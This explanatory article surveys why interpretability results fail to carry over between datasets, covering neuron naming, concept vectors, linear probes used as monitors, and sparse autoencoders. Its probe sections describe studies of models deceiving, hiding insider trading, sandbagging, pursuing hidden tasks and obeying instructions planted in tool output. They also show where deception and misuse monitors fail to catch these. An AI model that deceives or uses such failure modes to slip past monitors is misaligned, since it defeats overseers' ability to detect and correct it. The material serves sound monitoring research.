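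The next step is to calculate, for each zebra picture, whether a small move in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". Suppose that for one picture the score rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. A move along (0.6, 0.8) then changes the score at a rate of 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive, so 80 out of 100 gives a TCAV score of 0.8.

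A classifier will produce a direction from any two sets of pictures, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This filters out meaningless directions but protects less against bias in the concept pictures, which stay the same in every run. If all the striped things in those pictures are shirts, all 500 directions may partly reflect shirts rather than stripes. Sorting other pictures by the direction can reveal such a bias. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of chief executives, pinstripes came first.

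### One classifier, two sets of labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested both methods on a single network, a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used ADE20k and then Pascal, which are both parts of Broden. About half of the 123 neurons got very different names (60 in the paper's main text, 69 in its appendix), although all of them had passed the 0.04 cut-off with both datasets. Four of the neurons show the range of results:

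| Neuron | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal | ADE20k score | Pascal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 435 | runway | airplane | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | TV monitor | 0.193 | 0.086 |

The labels "runway" and "airplane" are easy to reconcile because the two often appear together, but the other pairs are not. Even a high score on one dataset is little assurance that a neuron will get the same label on another. Neuron 446 scored almost five times the cut-off for "pool table" but got a different label on Pascal.

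The neurons might respond to both of the concepts they were named for. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the cut-off for both names. That seems to rule out the explanation for most of them, but a neuron could respond to both concepts and still fail the check. If horses are rare enough in ADE20k, no neuron can pass the cut-off for "horse" there, even one that responds to every horse.

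Concept vectors varied even more. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector on ADE20k and another on Pascal, then compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average similarity was 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in one of its tables. Two random directions in a 512-unit layer like this one typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. Yet the vectors predicted their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal.

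Classifiers trained on different datasets can learn different directions for the same concept and still work well on their own datasets. Suppose that rocks raise the activations of two units by 1 each. In one dataset, water also raises the second unit and often appears without rocks, so a classifier for rocks learns to use only the first unit, giving the direction (1, 0). In another dataset, buildings have the same effect on the first unit, so the classifier learns (0, 1). The cosine similarity between these directions is 0. If the network's score for "coast" rises with the first unit and falls with the second, TCAV will show rocks raising the score when it uses the first dataset and lowering it when it uses the second.

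Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets' contents are the cause. Dogs, for example, are far more common in Pascal. A third method they tried explains a prediction as a weighted sum of concepts, and it listed "dog" among the top concepts for cornfields when it used Pascal but not when it used ADE20k. The same label can also cover different kinds of pictures. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

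They advise choosing a labelled dataset that matches the training data, and they offer a way to measure how close the match is. They reset the network's final layer and retrained it on the labelled images to imitate the original network's predictions. The retrained version agreed with the original on 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. For a bird classifier whose labelled images came from the same source as its training data, the figure was 89.3%. ADE20k therefore matches the scene classifier's training data better than Pascal does, but still not closely.

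They also advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they are meant to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to learn from image features than "bathroom". A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets probably isn't relying on toilets to recognise bathrooms.

The study covers these two methods on one scene classifier and two datasets, so the share of names that change could be quite different for other models or datasets. Matching the training data makes names more likely to hold for ordinary inputs, but someone worried about unusual inputs needs data that differs from the training set.

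### What the top examples leave out

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) agree that the choice of dataset matters but believe the BERT illusion also has another cause. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at sentences that activated a neuron strongly, so they never checked whether other sentences with the same pattern left it inactive.

Comparing a name with a unit's activity gives three useful counts. A hit is an input that fits the name and activates the unit. A miss activates the unit but doesn't fit the name, and a false alarm fits the name but doesn't activate the unit. Reading top examples measures only hits/(hits + misses), which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall and some other papers call precision. Intersection over union (IoU) is hits/(hits + misses + false alarms), so it falls if the name is too broad.

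Suppose a researcher reads the ten Quora questions that most activate a neuron and names it "song questions". The Quora collection contains 100 song questions, ten of which quote a lyric. A Wikipedia collection contains no song questions, but it has 100 sentences that open with a date. The table shows how well the name fits two possible neurons, using the same activation cut-off for both collections.

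| What activates the neuron | Tested on | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song questions that quote a lyric | Quora | 10 | 0 | 90 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| All song questions, and opening dates | Quora | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All song questions, and opening dates | Quora and Wikipedia | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the neuron responds only to quoted lyrics, Oikarinen and colleagues are right that reading beyond the top examples would expose the mistake, because the Quora collection contains 90 song questions that don't activate it. But if the neuron also responds to dates, the name gets a perfect score on every measure using Quora data, and only another collection can reveal the problem.

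Evidence from BERT suggests that both problems are real. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the same neuron's top-ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other. A single cut-off for all collections could have removed some of the weaker patterns. But the token trends used sentences from the whole range of activations and most of them still failed to carry over, so looking beyond the top examples would not have been enough.

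A researcher who scores the whole range also has to choose a good measure. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by corrupting the labels of correct names. They either removed a random half of a name's labels, which makes the name too narrow, or added random false labels until there were twice as many, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five clearly did, including IoU and ordinary correlation. Recall never fell when the name became too broad.

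AUROC also failed, mainly because many units are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs and a name fits exactly those ten. A broader name that also fits ten other inputs is wrong about half of the inputs it covers, so IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. AUROC only drops from 1 to 0.9995, because the ten errors are a small fraction of the 9,990 inactive inputs.

Labelling every input is expensive, so researchers often score a mixture of top examples and random ones. This can bring the original problem back. Say a unit is strongly active on 1,000 sentences out of 100,000, and a researcher reads 100 of those and 100 of the other 99,000. The name fits all 100 active sentences and 2 of the inactive ones. Without any correction, the IoU is 100/102, or 0.98. But each inactive sentence in the sample stands for 990 others like it, so the two false alarms represent about 1,980 sentences.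 The corrected IoU is 1,000/2,980, or 0.34. (With only two false alarms in the sample, even that estimate is rough.)

A unit can respond to different concepts at weaker activations than at its strongest ones. La Rosa and colleagues divided the activations of each unit in an image model into five ranges and named each range separately. One unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. By their count, which they describe as subjective, about 85% of units responded to unrelated concepts across the full range. An earlier study that looked only at the highest activations found 31%.

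But some of these extra names may be meaningless. The weakest range usually got a name such as "black or blue or grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same sort of name in every range of an untrained network, whose activations are essentially random. An untrained network is therefore a useful control for weak activations, much as random directions are for strong ones.

### How many labelled inputs a name needs

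A small sample can make a score inaccurate, even with a good measure and the right source of data. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) bounds this error in a simpler setting than network dissection, where each image as a whole either activates the unit or doesn't. If m images activate the unit, fit the name, or do both, the measured IoU is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of its true value with probability 1 − δ.

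Choosing the best of many names requires a wider margin, because one of them may score well by luck. With 1,197 candidate names, δ becomes 0.05/1,197 for 95% confidence in all the scores at once. Suppose a unit is active only on photographs of dogs. ADE20k has about 100 such photographs, so the margin for "dog" is √(10.8/200), or 0.23 in either direction. Pascal has about 1,200, so the margin there is 0.07. ADE20k's total of nearly 20,000 images is therefore a poor guide to how well it can test a particular name.

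Yan and colleagues also suggest reporting a set of plausible names instead of one. Their procedure draws many new samples from the labelled dataset, with replacement, and names the unit again for each sample. If the name is "dog" in 60% of the samples and "grass" in 35%, the researcher should report both.

Like the rule of three, both results apply only to the source of the images. Resampling Pascal shows how much a name depends on which Pascal images were included, but it can't produce a photograph that is only in ADE20k. So the procedure could easily give a neuron one name in every Pascal sample and a different name in every ADE20k sample.

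### Evidence from later models

No published study appears to have repeated the full BERT experiment on a current language model, but several have tested parts of it on later models.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* addresses the illusion directly, using GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. The study draws prompts from a mixed collection and chooses neurons by their output weights. If a neuron's output weights closely match the model's representation of the token "go", then activating the neuron makes "go" a more likely next word, whatever the prompt. This effect can be identified from the weights without a dataset, but the study still needed prompts to find out when the neuron becomes active, and it examined only the neuron's highest activations.

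Automatic naming lets researchers check far more neurons than people could read. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. The descriptions matched the real activations well, with a correlation of at least 0.8, for more than 1,000 neurons, but not for the vast majority. Oikarinen and colleagues note that this experiment scored descriptions on a mixture of top and random examples, so even some of the good scores may be too high.

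In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had AI agents propose several competing descriptions of features in Google's Gemma 2 models and test them on prompts written for the purpose. The resulting descriptions were better than those written in a single attempt. This supports testing a name before accepting it, but they didn't measure how often names change between collections.

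There is also some evidence that neuron selection is stable. *NeST* (2026) looks for "safety neurons" in Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Phi models by training a probe to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and using the result to select neurons. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, the selected sets had an average IoU of 77%. The sets also overlapped strongly when they changed the collection of harmful prompts. However, they kept the harmless prompts the same, so any quirk of those prompts could have influenced every selection. Selecting the same neurons every time also doesn't show what those neurons respond to.

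### A procedure for testing a name

These results suggest a procedure that is more work than reading ten examples, but still practical for a unit that matters.

1. Collect inputs from several sources that differ in kind, such as questions, encyclopedia articles, fiction and code. Set part of each aside for testing.
2. Use one activation scale for all of them. Record how strongly each source activates the unit, so that a pattern among weak activations in one source doesn't get the same weight as a pattern among strong activations in another.
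3. Read the top examples from each source and propose a name. Mix in sets for random directions and sets of random inputs, and don't tell the reader which is which.
4. Test the name on the inputs set aside, sampling from the whole range of activations. Count hits, misses and false alarms for each source separately, and correct for any oversampling of strong activations.
5. Name and score 19 random directions in the same way. If the unit were no different from a random direction, it would have only a one in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them.
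6. Try inputs constructed to fit the name, or to narrowly miss it, since even several sources will lack some of the cases that matter.

Some names will pass in one source and fail in the others, but a researcher can still report them with their source, as in "among questions on Quora, this neuron is most active on questions about songs". If a name does no better than names given to random directions, the researcher should look for a more meaningful direction before trying to improve the wording.

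## Training a probe on one dataset and using it on another

Researchers who train a probe start from a property instead of a unit. Developers increasingly use probes to monitor deployed language models, because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds almost no computation. Such a monitor has to work on inputs that its developers didn't have when they trained it.

### How training sets the direction and the threshold

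A linear probe computes a score z, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and converts it to a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Logistic regression, the usual training method, adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on labelled examples. The loss for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the probe gives to the correct label, so the loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Most researchers also penalize large weights. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Concept activation vectors come from the same kind of classifier.

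This procedure does not specify which property the labels stand for. Suppose a probe for deception reads two activations. The first is 1 higher when an answer is deceptive, and the second is 3 higher when an answer contains a denial. In the training set, every deceptive answer contains a denial and no honest answer does, so deceptive answers have activations (1, 3) and honest ones have (0, 0). Logistic regression with the usual L2 penalty gives the second activation three times the weight of the first, because that ratio separates the two groups using the smallest weights.

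A probe with weights of 1 and 3 gives deceptive answers in the training set a score of 10 and honest ones a score of 0. In a new dataset, an honest denial has activations (0, 3) and scores 9, while a deceptive answer without a denial has activations (1, 0) and scores 1. If the new dataset contains only these two kinds of answer, the AUROC is 0, even though the first activation alone separates honest from deceptive answers in both datasets.

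Someone also has to choose a threshold for turning a probe's scores into decisions, usually using a validation set kept apart from the training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. They deliberately used validation data that differed from the test data, to check whether the threshold would still work on a different kind of data.

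A strict threshold also needs enough harmless examples. If a researcher sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless inputs, the true false-alarm rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives 59 inputs as the exact minimum for showing, with the same confidence, that the rate is at most 5%. For 1%, the minimum is 299. The guarantee again holds only for inputs from the same source.

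### Deception probes trained on role-play

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on one dataset of answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three others. In the training set, Roleplaying, the model answers questions in simple scenarios that give it a chance to lie. In Insider Trading Report, it acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden its use of inside information, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none. In Sandbagging, it has instructions to underperform on some tasks.

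GPT-4o labelled the answers as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones. This left 231 answers for training, only 59 of them honest. For each answer, they averaged the layer 15 activations over all tokens.

The probe trained on Roleplaying had an AUROC of 0.706 on Insider Trading Report, 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Probes trained on part of each target dataset and tested on the rest reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. So the activations contained enough information to separate the labels in all three datasets, but the Roleplaying probe had learned the wrong direction.

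The target-trained probes needed only the first 100 principal components of the Roleplaying data, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. But a probe trained on a target dataset can rely on that dataset's surface cues, so its score doesn't show that the four datasets have anything in common.

A second experiment gives better evidence of that. Yoo and Skapars started with no components and repeatedly added whichever of the 100 most improved the AUROC on the target dataset, stopping when no addition gained more than 0.001. They used target labels only to choose components, and learned the probe's weights from Roleplaying. With 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging. Since the weights came from Roleplaying, these components must relate to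 deception in a similar way in both datasets.

They treat these scores as an upper bound on transfer, because the search uses labelled examples from the target dataset, which nobody would have for a new dataset. Adding one component at a time can miss the best combination, so the true upper bound may be a little higher. They scored each selection on examples that the search hadn't used, so the gains are unlikely to be due to luck.

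Simpler ways of choosing components worked less well. Components with the largest weights in the Roleplaying probe transferred about as badly as the full activations. Components with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target dataset did well on Insider Trading Report, but they did worse than guessing on Sandbagging when their weights were learned from Roleplaying.

Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose components without any target data. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the eight Roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast between them, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. A component that contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details got a 6, and one that contrasted talk of medical leave with talk of projects got a 3. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored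 6 in each of two runs.

A probe trained on those 19 components had an AUROC of 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, compared with 0.706 for the original probe and 0.929 for the search that used target labels, so it closed 78% of the gap between them. On Sandbagging, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, which closed 25% of the gap. Insider Trading Confirm was uninformative because the original probe already did well there.

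This result is promising, but it comes from one model, one training set and one layer, and the researchers chose that layer because it had transferred best in earlier work. The ratings also depend on top-activating examples from a single dataset, so they have all the weaknesses of that method. The medical-leave component's low rating may have been a mistake, because the search that used target labels had chosen that component for both Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging.

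### What the training examples contrast

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, investigated which parts of the training set-up matter most for deception probes. Each pair of training examples contains the same statement, once after a prompt to be honest and once after a prompt to be deceptive. The researchers ignored the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe would have to rely on the effect of the prompt rather than on whether the statement was true.

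They trained 2,000 probes for Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, facts, layer and tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the facts only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. This makes sense because only the prompts differ between the two classes, while changing the facts changes both classes in the same way. The percentages depend on the alternatives tried. All the fact sets consisted of simple statements or variations on them, so the small percentages for facts don't mean that the content of training data rarely matters.

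Probes trained with the standard prompts, which tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten test datasets. The prompt pair that did best on validation data reached 0.721. Picking the best pair for each test dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers used the test results to choose. The improvement wasn't all luck, since the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Probes trained on the target data scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

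On one of the ten, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more extreme case on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes for five types of truth transferred well to each other, but a probe trained on a type of lying the paper calls "expectation-inverted" had an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five. As in the example with denials, the probe's direction carries information but points the wrong way. Reversing it would give 0.72, but you would need labels from the new dataset to know that you should.

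### Surface cues and held-out datasets

Deception takes many forms, so it is perhaps unsurprising that one probe doesn't detect all of them. But probes for harmful requests have similar problems. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Accuracy was above 98% on new requests from the training datasets. On HarmBench and AdvBench, two other collections of harmful requests, the probes recognised between 0% and 43%. (Accuracy alone can't show whether the direction was wrong or the threshold was merely too high.)

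A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original datasets, with accuracies from 84% to 100%. To test whether the probes relied on similar cues, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% or more as harmless. They had evidently learned the phrasing of harmful requests in the training set. They also responded to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions like "How to kill a Python process".

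Ordinary testing misses this because it splits each dataset at random, which puts the same cues in both the training and test examples. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) instead trained probes on all datasets but one, tested them on that one, and repeated this for each dataset. The study used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, some harmless and some containing attacks on language models. A probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits, but 0.912 over all predictions when whole datasets were held out. The share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For three other models, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

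A classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time. After Fomin merged two related collections, six of the remaining 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was enough to know the label for most of them. Datasets with both labels had the problem too. On one that was half malicious, accuracy in predicting the label fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the training data excluded that dataset.

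The overall AUROC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. These scores may not be on the same scale, so part of the drop could come from pooling them. Pooling doesn't affect the drops in accuracy on individual datasets.

A held-out dataset also has to differ from the training data in more than topic. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all three datasets used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template's surface structure. A test on lies in another format would be more informative.

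Simple baselines are useful here as well. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a detector from the difference between the average activations of compliant and non-compliant texts. Over eleven datasets, its mean AUROC was 0.849 when they built it from the dataset they tested it on, and 0.728 when they held that dataset out. A word-count model also averaged 0.728, but the two did well on different datasets. On a collection of regulatory cases, the detector scored 0.783 and the word-count model 0.523, while on a set of legal questions the scores were 0.549 and 0.865. When the researchers held out all the safety datasets or all the compliance datasets at once, the detector fell to about chance on the held-out group.

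### When the ranking is good but the threshold is not

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, but a monitor uses a single threshold and usually has to keep false alarms rare. Suppose 2% of honest answers score higher than every deceptive answer and the rest score lower. The AUROC is then 0.98. A threshold that allows 2% of honest answers to be flagged catches every deceptive answer, but one that allows only 1% catches none.

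Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *AgentDecept*. They gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and judged whether the agents' reports misled the user. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught only 18.9% of the 37 runs that contained such a claim, compared with 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

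Those false-alarm rates are per turn, while the detection rates are per run. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce a false alarm in 15% of honest runs (1 − 0.99^16), and a 5% rate would produce one in 56%. False alarms probably cluster in the same runs, which would lower these figures, but someone who has to review every flagged run needs the rate per run.

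A threshold may also produce a different false-alarm rate on new data. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studies this as "calibration transfer", comparing the rate on a second set of harmless inputs with the intended rate. Gao trained probes to predict whether an AI agent would follow instructions planted in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions when the threshold was set for 5% false alarms. Sadhu and colleagues found false-alarm rates as high as 77% to 94% when they reused a threshold across domains, even where the direction still ranked examples fairly well.

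Labelled examples from the new source can fix a probe's threshold, but not a poor ranking. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five probes with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on their original task. On matched pairs, their AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. Even with new thresholds chosen from labelled matched pairs, their error rates were still 0.23 to 0.33.

### Whether more data solves the problem

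Real examples of deception or misuse are scarce, so researchers often have a language model write the training set. Checkervarty (2026) tested how well this works in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. The paper covers three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each property has four or six test datasets with different kinds of conversation. For instruction-following, one kind includes needless refusals and another includes replies that contradict a document.

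The table shows average AUROCs for probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B. For the second column, four language models each wrote 590 training examples from a description of the kinds of conversation in the test datasets. The third column shows the median result for a probe trained on real examples of one kind and tested on the others.

| Property | Trained on 590 written examples | Trained on one real kind, tested on others | Trained on the target dataset |
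|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.93–0.95 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86–0.91 | 0.75 | at least 0.98 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.71–0.93 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

When Checkervarty trained and tested probes on the same kind of conversation, real examples brought the AUROC to between 0.99 and 1.00. Adding more written examples raised it only to between 0.84 and 0.96 before it levelled off, so the written examples must differ systematically from the real ones. The AUROCs for written data may be slightly too high, because Checkervarty used real examples from the test datasets' sources to decide when to stop training.

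The number of examples a probe needs depends on how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on the others. If a property has K kinds and a probe trained on one has an AUROC of T on the rest, Checkervarty estimates that a mixed training set needs 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) times as many examples as a set containing only the target kind. If T is 0.5, the formula gives K, so each kind needs its own full set of examples. For instruction-following, with six kinds and T = 0.59, it gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. With real examples, the estimate was within a factor of two on 12 of the 14 test datasets.

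Probes trained on written reasoning also transfer only partly. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained probes on synthetic reasoning about dilemmas and tested them on a model's own reasoning. The probes could not predict the model's decision before the reasoning began, and could do so only as the decision took shape in the text. The synthetic examples may have been unusually realistic, because the model that wrote them had seen excerpts of the real reasoning.

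Training data also has to vary in whatever will change when the probe is used. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to detect attacks, then tested them on prompts that were often hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88% of the long ones. After training on long prompts, it missed 1.3%, but training took 22 times the resources. Changing how the probe combined tokens reduced the misses to 3% without training on long prompts. Neither remedy worked for every kind of input. The attention probe trained on long prompts still missed 29% of attacks in conversations with several turns, even though it had trained on such conversations.

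Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that large, varied datasets help, in *Telling FIBS*. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples and trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They then tested the probes on AI agents using software tools, including some agents instructed to pursue a hidden task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of agent tasks and 0.980 on another, although the training data was mostly artificial and other models had written nearly all of it. Performance was still improving at about 153,000 training examples.

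That result is much better than Fomin's, perhaps partly because of the data's composition. Most FIBS transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the researchers include both true and false replies. Recognising a transcript's source therefore doesn't reveal its label the way it did for most of Fomin's datasets. Fomin also tried seven standard corrections, such as giving some examples more weight, but none improved results on held-out datasets by more than 0.7 percentage points.

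Each smaller training set in the FIBS experiments drew equally on all 28 families, so the results show that more examples help but not how much the variety contributed. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for their detection rates using harmless steps from the test data, so those rates are best-case figures. Transfer also sometimes failed. The AUROC was only 0.63 for a model trained to underperform at maths and deny it, though the researchers suspect that this model didn't believe it had the hidden goal.

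### Testing a probe before relying on it

Someone who plans to use a probe on new data can test for most of these failures in advance.

1. Gather datasets from different sources and in different formats, with both labels in each where possible. Train a classifier to identify the dataset from the activations. If it succeeds, random splits will probably overstate how well the probe works elsewhere.
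2. Hold out each dataset in turn. Keep it out of every choice, including the layer and the training prompts as well as the weights. Report the results separately, because an average can hide a complete failure. One of Fomin's probes recognised 98.9% of the attacks in a held-out dataset, while the equivalent probe for another model recognised none.
3. Put a word-count classifier through the same test. If it does as well as the probe, the result gives no reason to think that the probe detects more than wording.
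4. Fix the threshold before looking at the test data, using at least 59 independent harmless examples for a 5% false-alarm rate or 299 for 1%. Count whatever a person would have to review, such as a whole run instead of a turn. Then report the false-alarm and detection rates that this threshold gives on the held-out data.
5. Train the same type of probe on part of the target dataset and test it on the rest.

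Comparing the transferred probe with one trained on the target dataset helps locate the fault. If the target-trained probe also does badly, the information may be missing from those activations, or a linear probe may be unable to read it. If it does well but the transferred probe ranks examples badly, the researcher needs a different direction and probably different training data. If both rank examples well but the transferred probe gives too many false positives, a new threshold may be enough. The target-trained probe should not replace the original without its own test on held-out sources, because it may depend on cues in the target dataset.

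## How training text shapes the features a sparse autoencoder finds

A probe can find a property only after someone has thought of it and labeled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, which makes it attractive to researchers who don't know in advance what a network represents. But it needs a large body of text, and which features it finds depends on how often each one occurs in that text.

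### Why rare concepts get few latents

Training balances reconstruction error against a penalty on active latents. For one token with activations x and reconstruction x̂, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

Here F is the number of latents, fᵢ is the strength of latent i, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each token.

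Training lowers the loss averaged over all tokens, so a latent for a common concept usually reduces it more than a latent for a rare one. Suppose a concept adds 4 to the activations along a direction of its own, and λ is 2. Without a latent for that direction, the squared error is 4² = 16 each time the concept appears. With a dedicated latent, the loss is lowest at a strength of 3, which leaves a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of 2 × 3 = 6. The latent therefore lowers the loss from 16 to 7, a reduction of 9 per appearance. If the concept appears on one token in a million, the latent lowers the average loss by 0.000009.

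The same latent could instead split a common concept into two finer ones. If that saves only 0.1 per appearance, but the common concept appears on one token in 1,000, the average saving is 0.0001 per token, about eleven times the saving from the rare concept. The rare concept would have to appear on about 11 tokens per million to match it. If the same network were studied on a different collection of text, where the rare concept appears on one token in 1,000, a latent for that concept would save 0.009 per token, far more than the split.

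Real training adjusts all the latents gradually and doesn't compare finished dictionaries, so this calculation describes a tendency, not a strict rule. A concept without its own latent may still appear in the reconstruction if several other latents can together rebuild its direction, though no single latent then represents it.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a collection of bird photographs in which very few birds had purple underparts. When the researchers looked for a latent that matched this label, none of the four images they retrieved showed the colour. They attribute this to the autoencoder having too few examples to learn a dedicated latent.

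A larger dictionary is the obvious remedy, but the share of live latents falls as it grows. *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and reports that 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents, respectively, were dead, meaning inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, so the last step made the dictionary eight times as large but gave only 4.3 times as many live latents. By the rule of three, a dead latent could still be active on up to three tokens in 10 million, and a constructed input might also activate it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) instead proposes specialised autoencoders for the rare concepts of a particular domain.

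### Web text and chats

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of training text matters for autoencoders trained on the activations of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. They trained one autoencoder on web text from The Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with language models. Each had 32,768 latents, was trained on 400 million tokens, and read activations from the middle of the model. The researchers also formatted the web text as if it were part of a conversation.

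The table shows how well each autoencoder rebuilt the activations. Variance explained is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for always guessing the average activation.

| Training text | Tested on | Variance explained | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 81.2% | 57 |
| Web text | Chats | 75.4% | 75 |
| Web text | Web text | 80.8% | 63 |
| Chats | Web text | 74.2% | 71 |

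Each autoencoder did better on the kind of text it was trained on, but only by about six percentage points, so someone who already had a web-text autoencoder might reasonably have used it to study chats.

The gap was much larger for refusal. Earlier research had linked refusals in chat models to a single direction, calculated as the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction from a few latents. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity differed between the two kinds of instruction, took the top few, and found the weighted sum of their directions that came closest to the refusal direction. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-text autoencoder to do better than a single latent from the chat autoencoder.

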